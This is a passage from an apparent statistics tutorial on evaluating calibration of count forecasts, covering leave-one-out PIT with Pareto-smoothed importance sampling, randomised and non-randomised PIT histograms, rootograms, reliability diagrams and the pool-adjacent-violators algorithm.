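Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model gives every product its own Poisson mean with a Jeffreys prior, and the shop has one day of data per product. A product that sold four units gets the posterior Gamma(4.5, 1), and its forecast has F(3) = 0.43 and F(4) = 0.57. The randomised PIT value is a random draw between these two numbers, so it is close to one half. A product that sold 40 units would also get a value close to one half, so except for products with very low sales, the check would give nearly the same result whatever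 the shop sold.

The effect is smaller in the five-day example, but still visible. Suppose both sales happened on the same day. The full posterior gives two or more sales a probability of 10.2 percent, so that day looks only slightly unusual. If we leave that day out, the remaining four days contain no sales, the posterior is Gamma(0.5, 4), and the probability is 1.6 percent.

Säilynoja and colleagues point out that too many PIT values near one half suggest that observations lie too close to their predicted means. An analyst could wrongly conclude that the forecasts are too wide, or miss that they are too narrow. Sabanés Bové (2009), in *Predictive Assessment of Bayesian Hierarchical Models*, concluded that results from the full posterior can be used only to check how well the model fits the data used to fit it, not how well it predicts.

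The bias depends on how flexible the model is relative to the amount of data. Tesso and Vehtari show that when the effective number of parameters is small compared with the number of observations, PIT values from the full posterior and from LOO forecasts are nearly the same. For a Poisson distribution with a single mean and 1,000 days of data, an analyst can use either. Frequentist forecasts checked on the data used to fit them have the same bias, and the same remedy applies.

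### Leave-one-out forecasts without refitting

Fitting a Bayesian model once per observation can take days, but the draws from a single fit already contain most of what LOO needs. If the observations are independent given the parameters, the posterior is proportional to the prior multiplied by f(y_i | θ) for every observation i. Dividing by one of these factors removes that observation. The analyst can therefore keep the existing draws and give draw s the weight

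w_s = 1 / f(y_i | θ_s),

so that parameter values that explained y_i badly count for more. The LOO forecast is the weighted average

F(k) = [w₁F(k | θ₁) + ... + w_S F(k | θ_S)] / (w₁ + ... + w_S).

This method, importance sampling, fails if a few draws get very large weights. Vehtari and colleagues make it more stable with Pareto-smoothed importance sampling (PSIS). They fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest 20 percent of the weights. They then replace those weights with the values expected from the fitted distribution and cap any that are still too large.

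The estimated shape parameter from the fit, k̂, also serves as a warning sign, because a larger k̂ means a heavier tail of weights. Above 0.5 the raw weights have infinite variance, though Vehtari and colleagues found that the method works well in practice up to about 0.7. *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation* (Riha, Jedhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the current threshold, which also depends on the number of draws S. It is the smaller of 0.7 and 1 − 1/log₁₀(S), so it is 0.67 for 1,000 draws and reaches 0.7 at about 2,200.

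For Poisson counts with a Jeffreys prior, an analyst can work out the shape parameter by hand. Leaving out a positive count y gives the largest weights to draws with λ near zero, where the weights grow like 1/λ^y. The posterior probability that λ is below a small number ε shrinks like ε^(x + 1/2), where x is the total count. The shape parameter is therefore y/(x + 1/2), as long as this exceeds 1/n, the value for a day without sales. If the two sales in the five-day record fell on different days, it is 0.4 for each of those days. If they fell on the same day, it is 0.8, and PSIS is unreliable. PSIS is thus least reliable for a day that accounts for most of the events, which is also the day that matters most to the check.

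### When the shortcut fails

If k̂ is too high for only a few observations, the analyst can refit the model without each of them. If it is too high for many, K-fold cross-validation takes less computation. *Supporting Bayesian modelling workflows with iterative filtering for multiverse analysis* (2024) also suggests moment matching, which shifts and rescales the draws to resemble the LOO posterior before weighting them. A low k̂ indicates only that the computation worked and, as *Bayesian model selection in the M-open setting* (2020) stresses, does not mean that the model predicts well.

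Reweighting the existing draws is likely to fail for one common model of overdispersed counts, in which each day has its own Poisson mean, drawn from a gamma distribution that all days share. The posterior for a day's mean depends heavily on that day's sales. Without those sales, the mean could be anything that the shared gamma distribution allows, and the existing draws may include few such values. Averaging over the day's mean before computing the weights fixes this. For this model, that means using the negative binomial PMF and CDF instead of the Poisson ones.

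The same difficulty arises when each store has its own mean and the analyst leaves out a whole store, but then the average over the store-level parameters often has no formula. Riha and colleagues compared 11 strategies for this case and found that taking this average made importance sampling much more reliable. A quick approximation to the average often worked well, while a more accurate method took longer. Even complete refits could give unreliable results if the averaging was poor.

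LOO forecasts share nearly all their data, so their PIT values are slightly dependent, which matters mainly for formal tests.

### Whether a Bayesian needs to be calibrated

Some Bayesians object that calibration is a frequentist demand. In their view, a probability expresses a degree of belief given the evidence, so a forecaster who has applied Bayes' rule correctly doesn't also have to show how often similar forecasts come true.

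A Bayesian model implies that its own forecasts are calibrated, as Dawid's result about coherent forecasters suggests. Suppose each round consists of drawing λ from the prior, generating data, issuing the Bayesian forecast f and then generating the next count. Since f(k) is by definition the probability of k given the data, k occurs with frequency f(k) among all rounds with the same data. It therefore also occurs with frequency f(k) among all rounds with the same forecast, which is auto-calibration. Anyone who believes the prior and the model must therefore expect calibrated forecasts, and persistent miscalibration is evidence against the prior or the model.

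Krüger and colleagues say it is widely accepted, following Rubin (1984) and Little (2006), that statisticians should evaluate Bayesian forecasts by frequentist principles. The prior is used to make the forecast but not to evaluate it. If PIT values show that the model is wrong, Krüger and colleagues recommend improving it.

The objection has some force when data are scarce. The Bayesian guarantee holds on average over values of λ drawn from the prior, not for each value. Across the imagined shops with a true mean of 0.4 and five days of data, the Bayesian forecasts give four or more sales an average probability of 0.9 percent, when the true frequency is 0.08 percent. The plug-in forecasts average 0.3 percent, which is closer, even though sales exceed their upper quantiles far more often than predicted. A Bayesian can fairly reply that nobody knew the mean was 0.4, and that the extra probability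 accounts for higher means that could have produced the same records. That defence weakens as data accumulate, because the posterior is narrow after several hundred days and any remaining miscalibration suggests a fault in the model.

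## Making and reading a probability integral transform histogram for counts

The ordinary PIT fails for counts because it places every observation at the top of its step in the CDF. To fix this, an analyst can spread each observation over the whole step, from F(y − 1) to F(y), either by picking a random point on the step or by dividing the observation among the histogram bars the step covers.

### A random point on the step

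The randomised PIT is

u = F(y − 1) + v [F(y) − F(y − 1)],

where v is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each observation. Under the Poisson forecast with mean 0.4, a day without sales gets a value between 0 and 0.670, a day with one sale gets a value between 0.670 and 0.938, and a day with two gets one between 0.938 and 0.992.

To prove that u is uniform when the forecast is correct, consider the step for some count k, which has width f(k). The outcome is k with probability f(k), and u is then equally likely to be anywhere on the step, so its density there is 1/f(k). Multiplying the two gives

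f(k) × 1/f(k) = 1.

The steps for 0, 1, 2 and so on fill the interval from 0 to 1 without gaps or overlaps, so the density is 1 everywhere. *Count-Model Validation and Vector NSI Inference with Public CONUS+ Reactor Spectra* (2026), which applies the method to counts from a reactor experiment, gives the same argument and stresses that the randomisation does not change the measured counts.

The result also holds when the forecast changes from day to day. Each day's u is uniform whatever that day's forecast was, so all the values together are uniform too.

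If the counts follow another distribution g, the same calculation gives a density of g(k)/f(k) on the step for k, so the histogram is too high where a count occurs more often than forecast and too low where it occurs less often.

Several statisticians arrived at this idea separately. J. Q. Smith used it in 1985 to check time series models, and Sylvia Frühwirth-Schnatter used it in 1996 for state space models, in which an unobserved quantity changes over time. A. E. Brockwell extended it in 2007 under the name "universal residuals". The best-known version, from Dunn and Smyth's *Randomized Quantile Residuals* (1996), converts u to the matching quantile of a standard normal distribution. Dunn and Smyth chose the normal scale because most people are used to reading normal variation, and because it is hard to tell a large residual from an outlier when all the values lie between 0 and 1.

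These residuals do not measure how many standard deviations a count is from its forecast mean. In the sales example, two sales in a day are 2.5 standard deviations above the forecast mean, but that day's residual is between 1.5 and 2.4.

Dunn and Smyth demonstrated the benefit of randomisation with 60 simulated observations, each a number of successes in three trials. The chance of success followed a curve, but they fitted a model without it. The ordinary residuals fell on four parallel lines, one for each possible count, which hid any other pattern. The randomised residuals clearly showed the missing curve.

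### The plot changes with every draw

A drawback of the randomised PIT is that two analysts with the same forecasts and data get different histograms. Suppose 160 of 200 days had no sales, and each of those days gets a random PIT value between 0 and 0.670. In a histogram with ten bars, scaled so that calibrated forecasts give each bar an expected height of 1, the random draws alone give the first bar's height a standard deviation of 0.23. An analyst could therefore repeat the draws until the histogram looked flatter.

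Dunn and Smyth handle the randomness by plotting four sets of draws and ignoring any pattern that doesn't appear in all of them. They tried this on a table of fathers' and sons' occupations and found more small counts than the model predicted. The cells with the most extreme negative residuals changed from draw to draw, but there were always too many such residuals. They argue that the randomness is harmless as long as no decision depends on a single draw.

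Applied work doesn't always follow this advice. *Count data modeling and forecasting of malaria incidence using generalized time series* (2026) describes a single randomisation step. With one draw, a reader can't tell which small features of a plot would reappear in a second draw.

Averaging the histograms from ten sets of draws would reduce the standard deviation in the sales example from 0.23 to 0.07. Averaging over infinitely many sets would reduce it to zero, and a formula gives the resulting histogram.

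### The histogram without random draws

Czado and colleagues replace the random point with a function for each observation. For observation i, with forecast CDF F_i and count y_i, the function is

- G_i(u) = 0 if u is at or below F_i(y_i − 1),
- G_i(u) = [u − F_i(y_i − 1)] / f_i(y_i) if u is on the step,
- G_i(u) = 1 if u is at or above F_i(y_i).

It stays at zero up to the start of the step, climbs in a straight line and stays at one afterwards. The analyst then averages these functions over all n observations,

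Ḡ(u) = (1/n) × [G_1(u) + ... + G_n(u)],

and, for a histogram with J bars, gives bar j the height

J × [Ḡ(j/J) − Ḡ((j − 1)/J)].

G_i(u) is the probability that the randomised PIT of observation i is at most u. Ḡ(u) is therefore the expected share of randomised values at or below u, and each bar's height is the average height of the corresponding bar in the randomised histogram over repeated draws. If the forecast is correct, the expected height of every bar is 1.

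The method divides each observation among the bars in proportion to how much of its step each bar covers. For ten bars and the Poisson forecast with mean 0.4, the division is as follows.

| Sales that day | Each of the six bars from 0 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.7 | Each of the two bars from 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.9% | 10.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 11.1% | 37.3% | 14.3% |
| 2 or more | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

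The version without random draws gives everyone the same plot and is less noisy. Over repeated samples of 200 days from a correct forecast, the first bar's height has a standard deviation of 0.21 with random draws and 0.05 without them. The reduction is smaller for the last bar, from 0.21 to 0.17.

The first six of the ten bars in the table always have the same height because they depend only on the share of days without sales. If all six are above 1, they therefore count as a single finding, that there were more days without sales than forecast.

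There is no reason to draw at random for a histogram, but the non-randomised version does not produce a single value for each day. An analyst who wants to plot residuals against price or weekday, or to run a test that needs one number per observation, still has to draw at random.

### Why the midpoint is not enough

A tempting shortcut is to use the midpoint of each step, F(y − 1) + f(y)/2, which needs no random numbers and gives one value per day. Its mean is correct. Under a correct forecast, the expected midpoint is the sum over k of

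f(k) × [F(k − 1) + F(k)] / 2 = [F(k)² − F(k − 1)²] / 2,

and because each term cancels part of the next, the sum is 1/2.

But the midpoints are not uniform. A fixed forecast gives only one midpoint for each count, so the histogram has a few spikes. Under a correct Poisson forecast with mean 0.4, 67 percent of the values equal 0.335, 27 percent equal 0.804 and the rest are above 0.96, which leaves seven of the ten bars empty.

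The midpoints also vary too little. A uniform variable has variance 1/12, or 0.083. Using midpoints discards the spread within each step, which leaves

[1 − (f(0)³ + f(1)³ + f(2)³ + ...)] / 12,

or 0.057 here. An analyst would see PIT values bunched towards the middle and conclude that a correct forecast was too wide. For a Poisson distribution with mean 10, the variance is only about 1 percent too small, but the values remain discrete and the bars uneven.

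Midpoints are more useful for measuring bias, where only the mean matters. The R package scoringutils (*R/metrics-sample.R*) computes the bias of an integer forecast as 1 − [F(y) + F(y − 1)], which is one minus twice the midpoint and averages zero for a correct forecast.

### What the shapes mean

Czado and colleagues illustrated the method with a simulation, which Paul and Meyer, in *Non-Randomized Version of the PIT Histogram (for Count Data)*, reproduce in R code. The computer draws 200 counts from a negative binomial distribution with mean 5 and size 2, whose variance is 17.5. It then compares them with three forecasts that all have mean 5:

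- a Poisson distribution, with variance 5;
- the true distribution;
- a negative binomial distribution with size 1, with variance 30.

The code labels the forecasts NB(5,0), NB(5,1/2) and NB(5,1), where the second number is one divided by the size.

When the forecast is the true distribution, every bar has an expected height of 1. The table gives the expected heights for the other two forecasts and for one that the original simulation doesn't include, a negative binomial with size 2 and a mean of only 4.

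| PIT value | Poisson, mean 5 (too narrow) | Negative binomial, mean 5, size 1 (too wide) | Negative binomial, mean 4, size 2 (too low) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 2.87 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.61 | 1.07 | 0.84 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.55 | 1.20 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.52 | 1.31 | 0.94 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.52 | 1.36 | 1.00 |
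| 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.55 | 1.32 | 1.08 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.65 | 1.15 | 1.23 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 1.97 | 0.66 | 1.67 |

A forecast that is too narrow gives a U-shaped histogram. The Poisson forecast gives counts of 0 or 1 a probability of 4 percent, but they make up 20 percent of the data and pile up at the left end. Counts of 10 or more have a forecast probability of 3 percent and a true frequency of 13 percent, so they pile up at the right end. The U is lopsided because the negative binomial distribution is skewed.

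A forecast that is too wide gives a hump-shaped histogram, because it assigns too much probability to extreme counts. If the forecast is too low, the histogram slopes upwards to the right, because the counts tend to fall in the upper part of the forecast distribution. If the forecast is too high, the histogram slopes downwards to the right.

With a sample of 200 counts, the bar heights vary around these expected values. Even for the true distribution, each bar has a standard deviation between 0.13 and 0.21, so heights of 0.7 or 1.3 are unremarkable and it helps to look for a pattern across several bars. The U and the hump are strong enough to show in a sample this size. The slope is weaker and, except in the last bar, could be mistaken for noise.

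U-shaped histograms are common in practice. *Bayesian Statistical Inversion for High-Dimensional Computer Model Output and Spatially Distributed Counts* reports a histogram with high edges and a low middle for satellite data from 2009 to 2011, and concludes that too many observations fell in the tails of the forecast distribution. However, that histogram used the continuous PIT, whose errors for small counts can distort the shape.

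The term "overdispersed" can cause confusion because it can describe either the counts or the forecast. When statisticians call counts overdispersed, they mean that the forecast is too narrow, which gives a U-shaped histogram. *The Probability Integral Transform (PIT)*, a tutorial for the Python package scores, instead applies the term to the forecast, so an overdispersed forecast is too wide and gives a hump. Aptech's *pitHistogram*, a manual page for the statistical software GAUSS, wrongly associates humps with intervals that are too narrow, so an analyst who followed it would widen a forecast that was already too wide.

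### The sales example in ten bars

The forecast in the running example is too narrow, so its histogram should be U-shaped. The first column of the table gives the expected bar heights, and the other two give the expected heights when the forecast stays the same but sales follow a Poisson distribution with a different mean.

| PIT value | Negative binomial sales, mean 0.4 (forecast too narrow) | Poisson sales, mean 0.2 (forecast too high) | Poisson sales, mean 0.6 (forecast too low) |
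|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.6 (each of six bars) | 1.20 | 1.22 | 0.82 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.96 | 1.04 | 0.94 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 (each of two bars) | 0.40 | 0.61 | 1.23 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 1.06 | 0.41 | 1.69 |

The first column doesn't look much like a U. Its first nine bars resemble those of a forecast whose mean is twice what it should be, and only the last bar clearly distinguishes the two faults. An analyst who noticed mainly the long high block on the left and the drop after it might lower the forecast mean, even though the mean was already correct.

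Summary numbers are misleading in the same way. The forecast here has the correct mean and is much too narrow, but these numbers suggest that it is too high and too wide. The scores package reports the mean and variance of the PIT values, which should be 1/2 and 1/12 but are 0.444 and 0.080. By the package's reading, a mean below 1/2 suggests forecasts that are too high, and a variance below 1/12 suggests forecasts that are too wide. The bias measure in scoringutils would average 0.11 instead of 0, which also suggests forecasts that are too high.

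The U is there, but the axis distorts it. Its left arm is the excess of zeros, and the step for zero takes up two-thirds of the axis. Its right arm is the excess of large counts, which the forecast considers so unlikely that they occupy a sliver at the far right. The density on each step, which is the true probability divided by the forecast probability, shows this:

| Sales | Part of the axis | Density |
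|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0.670 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 0.670 to 0.938 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.938 to 0.992 | 0.80 |
| 3 or more | 0.992 to 1 | 5.98 |

Sales of three or more units occur six times as often as forecast, but the histogram barely shows it. The last of the ten bars, from 0.9 to 1, also contains the step for two sales and part of the step for one, and both of these counts occur less often than forecast. The excess and the shortage nearly cancel, so the bar has a normal height of 1.06 even though the forecast is worst in this range.

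### How many bars to use

Using more bars makes the missed tail easier to see. The expected height of the last bar is 1.62 with 20 bars, 2.85 with 50, and 4.91 with 100.

Using more bars makes the histogram noisier. With J bars and n forecasts, the height of a bar in a randomised histogram has a standard deviation of about √(J/n) when the forecast is correct. This is about 0.2 for ten bars and 200 forecasts, and keeping the same precision with 100 bars requires 2,000 forecasts. Ten bars is therefore a sensible starting point for a few hundred forecasts, with more only if each bar would still contain about 20 observations.

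For small counts, most of the extra bars add no information, because cutting the step for zero into 60 pieces instead of six gives 60 equal bars. It is better to keep wide bars on the left and divide only the last one. In the sales example, splitting the last bar at 0.95 and 0.99 gives heights of 0.49, 0.80 and 4.91. In 200 days, a correct forecast would put about two days above 0.99, but this one puts about ten there. An analyst should choose the split before looking at the data, since some narrow bar will look unusual by chance.

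A plot without bars, such as Ḡ(u) against u, avoids this choice. A correct forecast gives a diagonal line. *Deep Negative Binomial Autoregression for Sparse Spatio-Temporal Counts* (2026) uses the randomised PIT to measure the largest gap between Ḡ(u) and u for its forecasts of weekly syphilis counts. One week ahead, the gap was at most 0.011, compared with 0.132 in the sales example. The agreement is close over most of the distribution but not necessarily in the extreme tail, where a gap of 0.011 would still allow twice as many PIT values above 0.99 as forecast.

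For checking the tail, *Goodness of Fit of Probabilistic Regression Models* recommends a Q–Q plot, which plots the sorted randomised residuals against normal quantiles. The normal scale stretches the ends that a PIT histogram compresses. In the sales example, every day with four or more sales gets a residual above 3.1. A correct forecast would produce about one such residual in 1,000 days, but the record would contain about 26, all well above the diagonal. Because the plot needs individual values, the analyst should repeat it with several sets of random draws.

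### Software

The R package surveillance computes the non-randomised histogram from a forecast CDF, which must equal 0 at −1, and uses ten bars by default. Paul and Meyer included a warning for forecasts that give an observed count zero probability. They also note that, because of an old bug, the "relative" argument plots densities when true (the default) and relative frequencies when false. The correct bar height is 1 for densities and, with ten bars, 0.1 for relative frequencies. For models of count time series, Probst and Liboschik provide a similar function in the package tscount.

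*Extracting and visualizing tidy residuals from Bayesian models* (Kay, 2024) shows how to build randomised quantile residuals from posterior draws, including for discrete outcomes. To check predictions, the analyst should again use held-out forecasts.

The Python package scores treats each PIT value as an interval, so it needs both ends of the step in F at the observation y. Its tutorial gives an example with an ideal forecaster and a quantity that is often exactly zero. If the user supplies only F(y), about 19 percent of the observations appear in the top tenth of the forecast distributions, and the histogram wrongly suggests that the forecasts are too low.

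The package scoringutils, which epidemiologists often use, estimates F(y) as the share of simulated counts at or below y. According to the change log on R-universe, the non-randomised histogram became the default in version 2.0.0, released in October 2024. Analysts who keep that default can ignore two problems with the randomised option.

One is a misprint in the documentation. The help page *Probability integral transformation for counts* gives the randomised PIT as F(y) + v [F(y) − F(y − 1)], which starts from the top of the step, F(y), instead of the bottom, F(y − 1). The misprint is still in the manual *Package 'scoringutils'* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), built on 30 June 2026. Later release notes for scoringutils mention a correction to the bias formula but none to this one. Anyone who programmed the printed formula would notice the error quickly, because a correct Poisson forecast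 with mean 0.4 would give no values below 0.67 and about 60 percent above 1, and a PIT value cannot exceed 1.

The package's code correctly starts from F(y − 1), but *R/metrics-sample.R*, as documented in April 2025, draws a single v for each repetition and uses it for every observation. With one repetition and a fixed forecast, all days without sales would therefore get the same transformed value, and a correct forecast would produce a bar at least 6.7 high. Repeating the draw helps only slowly, and with 30 repetitions, as in the help page's example, the height of the first bar would still have a standard deviation of about 0.44, however many days the record contained. Drawing a separate v for each observation removes this problem.

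## Comparing predicted and observed frequencies count by count

In the PIT histogram of the sales example, days with three or more sales together take up less than 1 percent of the axis, although the forecast is worst on those days. A plot with the counts on the axis gives these days more room. It compares how often each count occurred with how often it should have occurred according to the forecasts.

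### Adding up the forecast probabilities

For n forecasts with PMFs f₁, ..., f_n, the two frequencies of a count k are

- observed(k) = the number of cases with y_i = k,
- predicted(k) = f₁(k) + f₂(k) + ... + f_n(k).

Dividing the observed and predicted frequencies of each count k by n, the number of forecasts, gives the observed share and the average forecast probability. The forecasts are marginally calibrated if the two agree for every k, apart from chance. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2021) defines marginal calibration with the forecast CDF, F. The average F(k) must equal the probability of a count of k or fewer. For counts the two definitions are equivalent, because the forecast probability of k is the difference between F(k) and F(k − 1).

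The analyst has to average the probabilities, not the parameters. A worked example for the R package topmodels uses a Poisson regression for the goals at the 2018 football World Cup. Each team's mean depends on how much stronger it is than its opponent, judged from bookmakers' odds. For the opening match, the model gives Russia a mean of 1.77 goals and Saudi Arabia 0.87. Their probabilities of scoring nothing are 0.171 and 0.421, which average 0.296. A Poisson distribution with the average of the two means would give 0.268, which is too low.

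In the sales example, the forecast is the same every day, so the predicted frequencies for 1,000 days are 1,000 times the Poisson probabilities. The table compares them with the frequencies that the negative binomial distribution would produce on average.

| Sales | Predicted days | Days expected to occur | Difference | Difference of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 670 | 803 | −132 | −2.4 |
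| 1 | 268 | 107 | +161 | +6.0 |
| 2 | 54 | 43 | +11 | +0.8 |
| 3 | 7 | 21 | −14 | −1.9 |
| 4 or more | 1 | 26 | −26 | −4.3 |

A marginal calibration diagram, which Gneiting and colleagues introduced and Czado and colleagues applied to counts, plots such numbers as lines, with either one line each for the predicted and observed frequencies or a single line for their difference. According to the topmodels documentation, deviations are harder to see in these lines than in the bars of a rootogram. The scale also matters. On a plain scale, the error for one sale is about six times as large as the error for four or more, but the second error is more serious for a shop that predicts one day with four or more sales and gets 26.

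### Rootograms

A rootogram plots the square roots of the frequencies. The statistician John Tukey used rootograms in the 1960s and 1970s, for example to compare the heights of 218 volcanoes with a normal distribution. *Visualizing Count Data Regressions Using Rootograms* (Kleiber and Zeileis, 2016) extended them to regression models for counts, where each case has its own forecast distribution.

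The square root puts rare and common counts on a similar footing. If a count has a predicted frequency of m and makes up a small share of the cases, its observed frequency varies by chance with a standard deviation of about √m. The slope of the square root at m is 1/(2√m), so the square root of the observed frequency has a standard deviation of about

√m × 1/(2√m) = 1/2,

whatever m is. A gap of a given size is therefore about equally surprising for a count that should occur 50 times and for one that should occur five times.

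Rootograms come in three forms.

- In a standing rootogram, bars of height √observed rise from the axis, and a curve marks √predicted. The reader has to follow the curve to find the gaps.
- In a hanging rootogram, the same bars hang from the curve, so a misfit appears as a bar that stops above the axis or runs through it.
- In a suspended rootogram, the bars show only the difference between the two square roots.

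In the sales example, the hanging bar for zero starts at √670 = 25.9 and is 28.3 long, so it ends 2.4 below the axis. The bar for one sale starts at 16.4 and is 10.3 long, so it ends 6.0 above the axis. Kleiber and Zeileis recommend the hanging form unless the residuals are the main interest. For suspended rootograms, they subtract observed from predicted, while Säilynoja and colleagues subtract predicted from observed. A reader should therefore check which order a plot uses.

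Tukey suggested warning limits at ±1, which is two standard deviations. Kleiber and Zeileis compared these limits with 95 percent intervals from 10,000 data sets simulated from a fitted model and found little difference. The limits are less reliable for very common and very rare counts. For a common count with probability p, the standard deviation is √(1 − p)/2. This is 0.29 for zero sales under the Poisson forecast, so a gap of 0.8 is unusual even though it is within the limits. A count that occurs only once can never cross the limit, because √1 − √m is always less than 1. Under the Poisson forecast, a day with ten sales has a probability of about one in 50 billion, but its bar would stay within the limits. Grouping the large counts, as in the last row of the table, avoids this problem.

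Säilynoja and colleagues propose two changes. The first is to replace the curve and the bars with separate points, because a connected line suggests values between the whole numbers. Each predicted frequency has its own interval, and the observed frequency appears in red if it lies outside that interval. The second is to label the axis with the frequencies themselves instead of their square roots, while keeping the square-root spacing, so a reader sees "100 days" instead of "10". With 90 percent intervals and 48 different counts, about five observed frequencies could fall outside by chance, so some red points are normal.

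They find rootograms most useful when there are few different counts, or when neighbouring counts have very different probabilities. For data with a long tail, they suggest looking at the tail separately.

### The wave that overdispersion makes

The differences in the sales example are negative for zero, positive for one and two, and negative again for larger counts. Kleiber and Zeileis found the same wave-like pattern when they fitted a Poisson distribution to 100 counts simulated from a negative binomial distribution with mean 3 and size 2.

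Any Poisson distribution with a varying mean shows this pattern when compared with a Poisson distribution that has the same overall mean. The excess zeros arise because the probability of a zero, e^(−λ), falls steeply at first and then levels off as the mean λ rises, so days with a low mean add more zeros than days with a high mean remove. For example, if the mean is 0 on half the days and 0.8 on the other half, 72 percent of days have no sales, compared with 67 percent at a constant mean of 0.4.

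Counts can also vary less than a Poisson distribution implies. Kleiber and Zeileis give the example of 126 companies targeted by takeover bids. Only 7 percent received no further bid after the first, fewer than a Poisson regression predicted.

The shape of a misfit can also help an analyst choose the next model. Kleiber and Zeileis used data on 173 female horseshoe crabs, where the count is the number of extra males around a nesting pair. They fitted four models and compared them with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a measure of fit with a penalty for each parameter. Lower values are better.

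| Model | BIC | Pattern in the rootogram |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 931.0 | A wave, with too few zeros and large counts and too many counts from 1 to 4 |
| Negative binomial | 769.5 | No wave, but too few zeros and too many ones and twos |
| Hurdle Poisson | 755.1 | Exact match at zero, but a wave among the positive counts |
| Hurdle negative binomial | 736.8 | No clear pattern |

A hurdle model has one part for the probability that the count is zero and another for the distribution of the positive counts. The BIC only ranks the four models, but the rootograms show why the ranking came out as it did: a model had to allow for both extra zeros and extra variation. Other plots of the Poisson model each showed only part of this. A Q–Q plot of randomised residuals revealed the overdispersion but not the excess zeros, and a plain bar chart showed the excess zeros but hid the misfit among large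 counts.

### What the totals hide

A rootogram pools all cases, so errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a shop has equal numbers of quiet and busy days, with Poisson sales averaging 0.1 on quiet days and 0.7 on busy ones. A forecaster who knows these means but assigns each to the wrong kind of day still predicts the correct overall frequency of every count, including no sales on 70 percent of days, so the rootogram shows no error. But when this forecaster gives "no sales" a probability of 90 percent, it happens only half the time.

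For the same reason, a better model can have a slightly worse rootogram. The World Cup data contain 128 results, one for each team in each of 64 matches. The table compares the regression with a model that gives every team the same mean.

| Goals | Observed | Predicted with one mean for all teams | Predicted with means that depend on strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 | 35.0 | 37.7 |
| 1 | 48 | 45.4 | 43.5 |
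| 2 | 32 | 29.4 | 27.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 12.7 | 12.6 |
| 4 or more | 5 | 5.5 | 6.8 |

The first model's totals are closer to the observed totals in almost every row, though both sets of deviations are small enough to be chance. But the second model is better by the Akaike information criterion, another penalised measure of fit (359.4 against 372.9, where lower is better), because it distinguishes strong teams from weak ones, which the comparison of totals doesn't measure.

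A model can also match some totals by construction. A hurdle model handles zeros separately, so it reproduces the number of zeros in the data it was fitted to, even if it predicts poorly which cases will be zero. Säilynoja and colleagues consider bar charts almost always useless for binary outcomes, because even a model with a single parameter can match the proportions exactly.

Leave-one-out forecasts don't solve this problem. Suppose n₀ of n cases are zeros, and the forecast for each case is the share of zeros among the others. That share is (n₀ − 1)/(n − 1) for a case that is zero and n₀/(n − 1) for any other case. The predicted number of zeros is then

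n₀ × (n₀ − 1)/(n − 1) + (n − n₀) × n₀/(n − 1) = n₀,

which is again exactly the observed number. A mismatch in the totals is therefore evidence against a model, but a match at a count for which the model has its own parameter is not evidence for it.

### Checking one event at a time

To find errors that cancel in the totals, an analyst can choose one event, such as "no sales", and check whether it happens more often when the forecasts give it a higher probability. Each case i has a forecast probability, f_i(0), and an outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A reliability diagram plots observed frequencies against forecast probabilities, and the points lie near the diagonal if the forecasts are calibrated.

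The forecaster who confuses quiet and busy days clearly fails this check. The diagram has one point at a forecast of 0.90 and a frequency of 0.50, and another at a forecast of 0.50 and a frequency of 0.90. The Poisson forecast with mean 0.4 never changes, so its diagram has a single point, at a forecast of 0.670 and a frequency of 0.803, and adds nothing to what the rootogram shows.

The same method works for the event Y ≤ k, with F_i(k) as the forecast probability. Forecasts that are calibrated at every k are called threshold calibrated, but in practice an analyst would check only a few values that matter, such as zero and the number of units on the shelf.

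Most forecasts vary from case to case, so few cases share the same probability. The traditional remedy is to sort the probabilities into bins, for example ten of equal width, and plot one point per bin. The result can depend heavily on the bins. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, drew diagrams for daily rain forecasts in Niamey, Niger, from July to September 2016, and the diagrams looked very different with 9, 10 and 11 bins. Three months of daily forecasts leave only about ten cases per bin. With ten cases, the observed frequency of an event with probability 0.5 has a standard deviation of 0.16, and moving a boundary slightly can shift several cases into another bin.

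### The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm

Dimitriadis and colleagues let the data determine the bins. They assume only that events with higher forecast probabilities are at least as likely to happen as events with lower ones, and they apply the pool-adjacent-violators (PAV) algorithm from 1955. A tutorial from Stan, a Bayesian statistics software project, has an example with eight forecasts.

| Forecast probability | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 45% | 60% | 75% | 90% |
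|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| PAV estimate | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 67% | 67% | 67% | 100% |

The algorithm starts with the cases in order of their forecast probability and treats each outcome as a block of its own. Cases with the same forecast would start as one block. It then works from left to right and merges neighbouring blocks whenever the frequency falls:

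1. The first three outcomes, 0, 0 and 1, never fall, so they stay separate.
2. The fourth outcome is 0, which is lower than the 1 before it. Merging the two gives a block with frequency 1/2.
3. The fifth and sixth outcomes are both 1, so they stay separate.
4. The seventh outcome is 0. Merging it with the sixth gives 1/2, which is still lower than the fifth outcome, so the fifth joins the block too and the frequency becomes 2/3.
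5. The last outcome is 1 and stays separate.

The blocks serve as bins, and each estimate is the observed frequency in its block. Everyone who applies the algorithm to the same forecasts and outcomes gets the same diagram. The estimates have the smallest squared error and the highest likelihood of any that never decrease as the forecast probability rises. In the Niamey data, the algorithm put all of one weather model's forecasts between 17 and 38 percent into a single block, where it rained 12.5 percent of the time. It put those between 40 and 81 percent into another, where it rained 48.1 percent of the time.

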